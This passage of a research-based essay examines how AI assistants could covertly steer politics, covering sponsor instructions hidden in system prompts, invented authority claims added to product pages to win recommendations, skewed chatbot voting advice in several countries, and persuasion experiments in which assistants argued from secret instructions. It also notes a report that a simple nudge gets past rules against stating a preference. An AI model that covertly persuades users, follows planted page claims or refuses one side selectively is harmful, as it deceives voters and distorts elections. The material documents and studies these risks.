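None of these tests involved a political sponsor, and a model might treat one differently. Claude might refuse to promote the Civic Party because of its training in political balance, even if it would promote an airline. A sponsor could get round this by not mentioning politics. An instruction to favour one publisher's books looks like an ordinary commercial arrangement, even if all the publisher's books on housing take the same side. Some models also showed little caution about sponsors in another of Maier's tests. When users described serious money troubles and the system prompt promoted payday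 lenders, the two OpenAI models named such a lender or loan in all 200 replies.

### Famous names and borrowed authority

Someone without access to the system prompt can still influence which product an assistant picks, because models respond to how a product's own page describes it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the price, rating and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

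The models always chose a known brand over an otherwise equal unknown one, but in head-to-head comparisons the unknown brand needed an advantage of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings to win half the time. When Chu and Hou added made-up claims of clinical evidence to an unknown product's description, the models picked it 73% of the time. Sales pressure such as "limited stock" had little effect.

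If assistants treat books and newspapers the way they treat face cream, they will tend to recommend famous authors and newspapers when they have little else to go on. Their recommendations will then lean unintentionally to one side on any subject where most of the famous names take that side. The consultant in the planted scenario could also exploit this tendency. Adding a few lines about expert endorsements to the page of an obscure book against rent control might be enough to get it recommended over a better-known rival.

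The technique works best before competitors adopt it. When one unknown brand used the authority language, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine unknown brands used it, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%, because the claims no longer set any brand apart. Similarly, the effects might largely cancel out if both campaigns in a race hire consultants, but in a city council race where only one side has thought of the technique, that side would keep its advantage.

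### Which products are political

A hidden preference becomes political when the favoured product carries a political argument, as books and newspapers do, or sends money to a political side. A newspaper subscription is probably worth more to a sponsor than a book, since one successful recommendation delivers new articles every day for months. Donations to causes send money to a side, and some causes also carry an argument. If Rosa asks where to donate to help homeless people, Shelfmate could top its list with a charity that also campaigns against rent caps.

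Recommending an ordinary firm can also carry a political preference if people associate the firm with one side. Researchers call it political consumerism when people buy from a company, or avoid it, because of its politics. Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, studied it with payment-card records that cover about a fifth of American consumer spending. They identified 116 occasions when a firm took a controversial social stance, and used people's donations to political committees and charities to infer who was likely to agree.

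After a firm took a widely known stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more there over the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The effect faded but was still visible a year later. These figures cover only people committed enough to donate and the most widely noticed stances. When a quarter of consumers had heard about a stance, the firm's total revenue rose by about 3% in the first month. Conway and Boxell review earlier studies of single companies, which differ on whether a stance gains more business than it loses. One found that the food company Goya gained sympathetic customers without losing others, while another found that Walmart lost more visits than it gained after supporting tighter gun control.

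This research shows that political views affect purchases. It doesn't show that buying from a firm moves customers toward its politics, which Conway and Boxell did not test. An assistant that quietly favoured firms on one political side would therefore shift money to them, and the political effect would depend on how the firms and their owners used it.

Covert steering could also interfere with political consumerism, because people can reward or punish a firm for its political positions only if they know them. An assistant that mentioned one coffee chain's political controversy but not another's would be using the same one-sided caveats that worked in the book experiment. It might lead a user to spend money against her own convictions.

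### From a product to a vote

There is little evidence that a political product changes its buyer, and it predates AI assistants. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, ran the most useful experiment. About a month before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, they gave randomly chosen households a free ten-week subscription to either the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times*. A control group got neither paper. After the election they interviewed 1,081 people.

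The *Post* raised the share of people who said they had voted for the Democrat by 7.2 percentage points, and the conservative *Times* also raised it, by 6.0 points. Gerber and colleagues found no clear effect on what people knew about the news or thought about the issues. Their sample was small, so the true effects on voting could be close to zero or about twice these estimates, and they could have missed a real difference between the papers. They suggest that both papers were reporting a bad autumn for Republicans, and the news mattered more than the slant.

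A product's political slant is therefore a poor guide to its effect on readers. Someone who had paid to get the *Times* to voters to help the Republican might have achieved nothing, or helped his opponent.

The evidence on books is more direct but weaker. In 2007 the University of Pennsylvania sent its incoming students *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's critical account of the American food industry. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* (2013) compares the views of 320 of these students with those of 274 older students who had not been sent it. The new students scored about one point higher on an eleven-point scale of agreement with the book's themes.

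A year later, students who had been sent the book scored almost the same overall as students who hadn't, though they remained more opposed to corn subsidies, the most plainly political item on the list. Students weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and the university also held lectures and discussions about the book, so the effects can't be attributed to the book alone. An effect that fades within a year could still last from a recommendation in October to a vote in November.

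### A thousand book buyers

Suppose 1,000 people ask Shelfmate for a book about housing, and one in five of the books it shows them is a sponsored title arguing against rent control. If they behave like the participants in the book experiment, 224 would choose a sponsored title from a search page that merely listed it first. If Shelfmate used concealed persuasion, 407 would choose one, so the steering would account for 183 of those choices.

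People may choose a book without wanting it much. About 35% of participants kept their book when they could have had a dollar instead. At that rate, 64 of the 183 would keep theirs, and fewer would pay full price. Of the Pennsylvania students, whose university had asked them to read Pollan's book, 53.6% read all or most of it. At that rate, about 34 of the 64 would read all or most of the sponsored book.

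Nobody knows what share of those 34 readers would vote against Measure 4 because of the book, having otherwise voted for it or stayed at home. If it were one in ten, the steering would win three or four votes for every thousand people who asked, and if it were one in a hundred, one vote for every 3,000. Some of the readers already opposed the cap, and a few might dislike the book enough to vote the other way. The newspaper experiment can't supply this figure, because it tested a daily paper rather than a single book and did not find that votes followed the paper's slant.

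Even the first guess gives a small total. If one voter in a hundred asked Shelfmate for a housing book, three or four votes per thousand users would be about three or four votes per 100,000 voters, which would matter only if Measure 4 were almost tied. A sponsor would gain more votes by using a popular assistant, promoting a subscription instead of a book, or promoting many products over many months, but each of these would add another unmeasured number to the estimate.

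The calculation also leaves out the 593 people who chose a different book but still read Shelfmate's descriptions. If the description of the sponsored title mentions that rent caps can discourage new building, all 1,000 users see that argument, whether or not they buy anything. This could matter more than the book does. The nearest evidence comes from a study of conversation rather than shopping. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot which covertly argued about an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary between people.

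No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to be steered towards a political product and then measured their opinions or votes. Salvi and colleagues list political communication among the subjects for future work. Their design would need few changes to test this. The catalogue would include political books, every participant would receive a copy of the book they chose, and a month later they would answer a question about rent control.

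## How an assistant turns a question into voting advice

Rosa could also ask Shelfmate which party to vote for. Voters have been able to ask software this since at least the mid-2000s, through websites called voting advice applications. These use a simple formula, so it is easy to see how a hidden preference could change the result. Chatbots make similar choices without a formula, and tests in several countries have found that their advice favours some parties over others.

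### How a voting advice application finds a match

A voting advice application shows the voter a list of policy statements and asks how far she agrees with each. Its makers have already recorded where each party stands on the same statements. The tool then calculates which party is closest to her. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is one of the most popular, and Dutch voters use StemWijzer and Kieskompas. A common version of the formula is:

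agreement = 1 − (weighted sum of distances ÷ largest possible weighted sum)

The distance is the number of points between the voter's answer and the party's. The weight is the number of times a statement counts, so a voter can give more influence to issues she cares about. Dividing by the largest possible sum turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%.

Suppose a tool for Rosa's city council election uses three statements and a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Rosa strongly supports a rent cap (4), strongly opposes higher parking charges (0) and has no view on library hours (2). Party A's answers are 4, 2 and 2, and Party B's are 2, 0 and 2. Each party is two points away from Rosa on one statement and matches her on the other two. The largest possible distance is 12, or four points on each statement, so both parties score 1 − 2/12, or 83.3%.

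If the rent cap counts double, the largest possible distance rises to 16. Party A is still two points away from Rosa, so it scores 87.5%. Party B disagrees with her about rent, so its distance doubles to four points and its score falls to 75%.

| Version of the tool | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| All statements count equally | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Rent cap counts double | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Parking charges count double | 75.0% | 87.5% |
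| No statement on parking charges | 100.0% | 75.0% |

Rosa's opinions and the parties' opinions do not change from row to row. If the tool's owner preferred Party B, he could secretly double the weight on parking, and Rosa would get a precise-looking score that favours Party B.

He could also do it without changing the weights. Asking about both a rent cap and a rent freeze would give the same scores as counting the cap twice, provided everyone answered both statements alike. Recording Party A's position on parking as 1 instead of 2 would raise its score from 83.3% to 91.7%. And when two parties tie, one still has to be listed first, and alphabetical order would put Party A at the top for every voter with Rosa's views.

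Honest tools also have to make these choices, which affect their advice. But their makers nearly always publish the method (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*), so a party that thinks a tool has treated it unfairly can redo the calculation and complain.

### What a chatbot does instead

A chatbot asked for voting advice writes a plausible reply to whatever the user has typed. Nobody designed it for giving such advice, and it has no fixed statements, weights or table of party positions unless someone connects it to one. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, observes in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that no AI company has an interest in advertising its product as a political adviser. The chatbot's answer can tilt at several points as it is produced.

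An assistant first has to guess what the user cares about. Chris Johnson, a Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidates in Georgia's May 2026 primary were the most libertarian. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ChatGPT resisted at first, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor when Johnson told it to go by the candidates' voting history. A libertarian might care most about taxes, guns, drugs or government surveillance. Johnson hadn't said which, so the model had to decide how much weight to give each issue, and he couldn't see those weights. He said afterwards that he wasn't sure everything was correct.

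The guess may also depend on who is asking. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, three researchers collecting chatbots' answers about American elections told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. One of them, Adam Berinsky, still advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. But more than three-quarters of respondents in a British survey by the London School of Economics considered AI-generated information neutral, according to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*.

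Next, the chatbot needs information on the parties' positions. If it relies on its training, it will miss promises that parties made during the campaign. If it searches the web, how it describes a party depends on the pages it finds. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier work in which models had trouble identifying German parties' positions correctly, judged against the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

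A voting advice application can rank every party, but a chatbot's reply may discuss only two or three, and a user who doesn't know the others exist won't ask about them. The order of the parties could matter too, though in the book experiment first place alone had little effect and the wording had a large one. A chatbot can favour a party through wording without recommending it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of AI systems before Sweden's September election, notes that these systems might describe one party as more responsible or credible than another on an issue. Shelfmate could tell Rosa that Party A "has long campaigned for tenants" or that its plan "worries local builders".

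### The right side but the wrong party

Eight days before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with the online voting guides StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Its announcement, *AP warns* (2025), reported that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

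The authority tested the chatbots with invented voters whose views matched those of particular parties, according to the news aggregator Particle News. An accurate tool would have recommended the matching party to each voter. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that right-wing voters instead tended to get the PVV, which received about 30% of all recommendations, and left-wing voters tended to get GroenLinks-PvdA, which received about 25%. De León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam add that the chatbots hardly ever recommended four parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to voters who matched them perfectly.

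Atkinson and Saproza found a similar problem in Germany. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The survey asked where each person stood on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, asked which party each person should vote for, and compared its advice with the result of a weighted formula that used experts' ratings of the parties. Their formula leaves out the division step, but that doesn't affect which party comes first, because it would divide every party's distance by the same number.

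Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to about 19%, a difference of roughly 600 people. Gemini recommended the Left Party to only 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with other parties on the right, and Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the voters the Left Party lost.

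In both countries, the chatbots generally identified the voter's side correctly but chose the wrong party within it. This may be partly because they had to name a single party. If a model associates right-wing views slightly more strongly with the PVV than with its rivals, it could name the PVV almost every time, whereas a list of percentages would show the voter how close the other parties were. This kind of error matters most where voters have several parties on their own side. It could also matter in an American primary, where all the candidates usually belong to one party. Users may well accept such advice because it broadly fits their views.

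The evidence doesn't support the idea that skewed voting advice comes from the models' own politics. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared models' positions with those of German parties. ChatGPT-4o agreed most with the Left Party, at 80.7%, and least with the AfD, at 25.4%. If models recommended the parties they agreed with, we would expect chatbots to send too many Germans to the Left Party and too few to the AfD. In a separate study, Gemini did the reverse. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different models.

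A Danish experiment is more convincing because it tested the same group of models on both their own positions and their voting advice. In early 2026, a team led by Stephanie Brandl had models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families respond to the statements in Danish voting tests. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that all of them landed at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. The team also asked chatbots to advise fictional voters, whose views it had copied from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately often recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the Conservatives or Venstre, another established right-wing party, first.

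Asking a chatbot for its opinions is therefore a poor way to predict whom it will recommend. The Danish team gave the models no background information, so the models relied on what they had learned in training, and web pages planted during the campaign can't explain the result.

### When the question gives no position

Researchers at UOC, the Open University of Catalonia, put 61 questions to five assistants in four languages, for a total of 1,220 queries. One question was "Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" The PSOE, the centre-left party of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, led the recommendations on every platform and in every language, according to Ara's *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez*. The conservative PP appeared in nearly every answer, with a visibility score of 96.3%, but its recommendation rate was only 28.2%. The far-right Vox stayed below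 6%.

These figures show which party benefits when a user gives only a topic, as many people probably do. They can't be used to measure how often the assistants were wrong. A person worried about housing may want rent controls or fewer restrictions on building. Since the question doesn't specify which, the assistants had to assume the voter's position as well as the parties', and no formula could have produced a correct answer to compare with theirs.

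XYZ attributes the PSOE's lead to its websites, which had many question-and-answer sections and tables that chatbots could read easily. The format may have helped, but the PSOE differs from its rivals in many other ways, such as being in government. To test the explanation, someone would have to change a party's website and compare chatbots' recommendations before and after.

Assistants also recommend American candidates, as McQue reported. Literate AI, a consultancy, said in a press release, *AI is already influencing New Jersey’s Governor’s Race* (2025), that assistants recommended a candidate in more than 80% of its queries about issues in that race. It also said that a simple nudge was enough to get around any rule against expressing a preference.

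### Why left-wing voters in Japan got the Communist Party

The largest of these experiments took place in the week before Japan's lower house election on 8 February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose one of eleven parties for an invented voter. They asked 36,300 times, varying the voter's sex and region and whether the voter lived in a city. Most of the voters also named one issue as the most important and took a left-wing or right-wing position on it. All the models could search the web.

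The voter's opinion mattered far more than her background. Saying that she opposed changing Japan's constitution raised the chance of a recommendation for the Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Saying that she supported a change raised the chance of a recommendation for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 points. Her background never made a difference of more than 7 points.

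The Communist Party and two smaller parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, all oppose changing the constitution, and they are equally far to the left on this issue and on nuclear power. A model should take the voter's opinions into account, but for a voter who mentions only the constitution, the formula would produce a tie among the three. The models kept breaking such ties in favour of the Communists.

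The models did not always favor the Communists. When the voter gave no opinion, four of the five recommended them less than 2% of the time, and three recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of cases. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary conversation, because mentioning a single issue makes ties common and a real user might say more. Still, a party that wins nearly every tie could gain many recommendations from people who ask short questions.

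Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on its free website, while many major Japanese news organisations try to stop AI companies' software from reading their pages. Party websites, mostly the Communists', were the main type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers. In a separate test, the models were asked to sort web addresses into news and public relations, and they often classed *Akahata* as news. Miyazaki and Hall accept that this isn't clearly a mistake, since *Akahata* has signed editorials and looks like any other online newspaper.

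This explanation is plausible, but other results in the same study count against it. The version of xAI's Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48.0% of its answers, far more than GPT-5 Mini did. If open access to party pages were the main cause, Grok should have recommended the Communists less often, but the Grok models showed some of the largest effects. Letting Grok also search the social network X greatly changed its sources, yet no party's share of recommendations changed by more than 1.9 points. The Communist Party's website remained one of the most cited in both versions, so it could still have influenced the recommendations. Removing only that website from the search results would be a more direct test.

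In March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall tested four newer models, each its company's most advanced at the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When given left-wing opinions, these models also recommended the Communist Party.

The Japanese study also found that refusals to give advice can affect one side more than the other. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party in 20.2% of all queries, but in 37.9% of those from voters who took the right-wing position on foreign workers. The Grok models never refused. A provider could steer voters by having its assistant recommend parties to one side's supporters but tell the other side's that it doesn't discuss politics, which would look like caution.

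### Why none of this proves intent

Chatbots favoured different parties in different countries, which makes a common political plan unlikely. They over-recommended the far right in Germany, both the far right and the green left in the Netherlands, the Communists in Japan and apparently the governing centre-left in Spain. In Japan, models from three competing companies chose the same party, and Miyazaki and Hall conclude that no single company's decisions could explain this. The Dutch authority also attributed its results to the way chatbots work rather than to deliberate manipulation, according to Particle News.

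Ordinary causes could account for much of the tilt. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be more prominent in Gemini's training data because the media write about it so much. Gemini may also rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would make it more likely to recommend the AfD to voters who want less immigration.

But these tests recorded only the answers, which could look the same with or without intent, as in Rosa's four scenarios. To establish intent, an investigator would need the system prompt, payment records, or messages between the people involved. Large unintended errors can also help a dishonest provider hide deliberate steering. When a chatbot already recommends one party about one and a half times as often as the formula does, an outsider can't assume that a similar excess elsewhere is deliberate.

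*Akahata*, like the campaign pages written for chatbots, is at most a borderline case of covert steering, because the Communist Party publishes it under its own name.

### The case for asking anyway

A biased adviser may still be better than whatever the voter would have used instead. Yamil Velez, a Columbia political scientist, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer, noting that few people will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have told voters to use a search engine, but he thinks the assistants have become increasingly accurate. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who asked Claude for bullet points, said he spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour on this one.

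The argument for asking an assistant is strongest for local races. David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell, gave an AI model an hour-long video of a forum for school board candidates and asked which of them best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the reasoning behind his choices. Few voters would have watched the whole video, and some would have picked a familiar name or left that part of the ballot blank. School board races also often lack a voting advice application.

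Atkinson and Saproza provide the strongest figures in favour of chatbot advice. If the German voters had followed Gemini's recommendations, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their views than the one they chose. About a third would have voted the same way, and just over 12% would have voted for a party further from their views. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer, on an eleven-point scale, to the party's position on an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. The least interested and least educated are also the least likely to use a voting advice application.

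However, the comparison favours Gemini. The researchers scored every vote on the three issues they had told Gemini to consider, while the voters may have cared about pensions, the war in Ukraine or the candidates themselves. Almost any method based only on those three issues would have scored higher than the voters. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people have other good reasons to choose a party. They also list each person's actual vote as a column in the data they prepared for Gemini, although they say it based its advice only on preferences and priorities. If Gemini had access to the votes, it may have copied some of them.

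By the same measure, Gemini missed the best available party for 32% of voters, while the formula would have found it every time. So the study supports using a chatbot over doing little or no research, but not over using a good voting advice application.

Basic accuracy also varies by model and language. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 about elections in ten American states. Most of the questions were about practical matters such as registration and postal voting. In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers to these practical questions were accurate and complete, compared with 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 61% to 66% for the other four models. About 12% of all the English answers were wrong or out of date in ways that could have affected someone's ability to vote. Across the six models, the share of accurate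 and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

These figures may be too pessimistic for the country as a whole, since the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They also reached five of the six models through a service for programmers, which may lack the election safeguards in the apps that voters use. But advice about candidates is probably less reliable than answers about postal voting, because a model can look up the official rules on postal voting, while there is no official answer to which council candidate would do most for tenants.

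The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente and colleagues' organisation, had previously found that outsiders can influence chatbots by targeting subjects with few authoritative sources. Local races have few such sources, which leaves room for planted pages. Voters in these races are therefore the easiest to mislead, although they also have the most to gain from an honest assistant.

Better data would reduce this risk while still letting voters get help. Tech Policy Press argues for keeping chatbot advice accessible while limiting dangers such as the influence of advertisers. Velez would like assistants to use a curated and verified database of candidates' positions, and Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* recommends that election commissions publish parties' positions in machine-readable form. Hall says in the same piece that a second problem would remain: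 how an assistant should turn a voter's values into advice.

One solution would be to have the assistant handle the conversation but use a published formula to match voters with parties. Shelfmate could ask Rosa about rent, parking and libraries in ordinary language, look up the parties' positions in the official database and show her the calculation. She would learn that Parties A and B were tied, and that the choice depended on whether she cared more about rent or parking.

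## How far steering changes opinions

A biased answer affects an election only if it changes how someone votes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that assign people to discuss politics with a chatbot. One such conversation usually changes opinions more than a campaign advert does, but when researchers hid the persuasion in eight weeks of everyday chatbot use, the effect was about a tenth as large.

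### Arguing for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 US presidential election. Each participant chatted with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of messages. The team ran similar experiments with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election.

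After the conversations, Americans who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of both chatbots, which pushed people in opposite directions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in American conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

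A shift of two or three points need not change a vote. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the study, a referee noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Still, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chat than after the pro-Trump one. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

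The biggest shift came in a smaller experiment closer to Rosa's situation. Lin's team had 500 people discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 who had no strong view, those whose chatbot argued for the measure were 22.7 points more favourable afterwards than those whose chatbot argued against it. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, compared with a control group. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics policy.

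It is less clear how long these effects last. When Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, a comparison of each person's earlier and later changes showed that participants had kept about a third of their immediate change in candidate preference. A direct comparison of the two groups suggested that about a quarter of the original gap remained, too little to distinguish from zero.

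None of this persuasion was covert. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Facts persuade, even when some are wrong

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the chatbots moved people's agreement with a policy statement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale across all conditions. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants had kept between 36% and 42% of the effect. This is firmer evidence of lasting change than the American follow-up, because the groups were much larger.

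The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Lin and colleagues also found that facts mattered in Poland, where telling the chatbot not to use them cut the gap between the two sides from 9.9 points to 2.2.

Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered much less, adding only 0.4 points in the British experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Shelfmate's note that Rosa rents her flat may therefore help a sponsor less than plenty of arguments about rent caps.

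The studies differ on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle's team found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Hackenburg's British study probably deserves more weight because it was larger.

More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Across the British experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

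However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no more people. A sponsor could probably insist on true statements and still persuade almost as many people.

### When nobody announces the bias

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to covert steering. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, without telling them it might be biased. The researchers created the biased versions by adding hidden text to each message.

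In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. All three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different topics. For example, the conservative version talked more about safety.

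In the other task, people learned about little-known policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About four in five began by asking what the policy was, as they might with an ordinary assistant. The biased versions often shifted people's opinions in this task too, including those of people from the opposing party.

Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased version correctly said it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected people from it. But only 101 people had noticed, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also measured opinions only straight after the chat.

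Deliberate steering seems to change opinions far more than unintended lean does, at least in a single conversation. Aldahoul and Ibrahim had American voters discuss a policy with a model. Telling the model to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with giving it no such instruction. They found no persuasive effect without the instruction, and their results rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

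One of Fisher's results seems to point the other way. On policies that liberals usually support, such as building multifamily housing, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. An unintended lean could have caused this. But everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so people may simply have liked the policies more after learning about them. Neither study tested whether the effect of a slight lean adds up over months of use.

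### Getting supporters to act

A sponsor may not need to change anyone's opinion if it can get more of its own supporters to vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, that tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

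Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with non-political chats. In the second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations.

Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

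Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the United States. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters rate themselves roughly 2.5 points more likely to vote on a 100-point scale, without making the other side's supporters noticeably less likely to vote. The effect was not significant overall in Canada.

This suggests a form of steering that needs no political argument. Shelfmate could remind users who dislike rent caps about the postal voting deadline and say nothing to those who like them. Every reminder would be accurate, and the stored notes on each user would help Shelfmate choose whom to remind, even if they did little to improve its arguments. Nobody has tested this, though, and voting takes more effort than signing a petition. The researchers also note that they paid people to have these conversations, and that it may be hard to get the public to have them without pay.

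### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues designed their experiment to test what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade users only when an opportunity arises. They built an assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began in August 2026.

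The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used an assistant with a secret addition to its system prompt, while the other two groups used the same assistant without the addition. At the end, 632 people from those two groups had one openly persuasive conversation, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers paid all participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

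The assistant's secret instruction was to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. If a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the assistant could add a sentence or two about basic income, but only once and only where there was a natural opening. A second AI model checked the replies and removed closing paragraphs in which the argument looked forced.

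Velez's team chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday conversations lead to it. An AI company could also plausibly promote it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to job losses from AI.

Even so, the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested money-related questions on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

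| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.069. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could be due to chance, since the data also fit a shift of nearly four points or a slight shift in the opposite direction. Weekly surveys found no clear effect at any point during the eight weeks. Because the final effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

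### What users noticed

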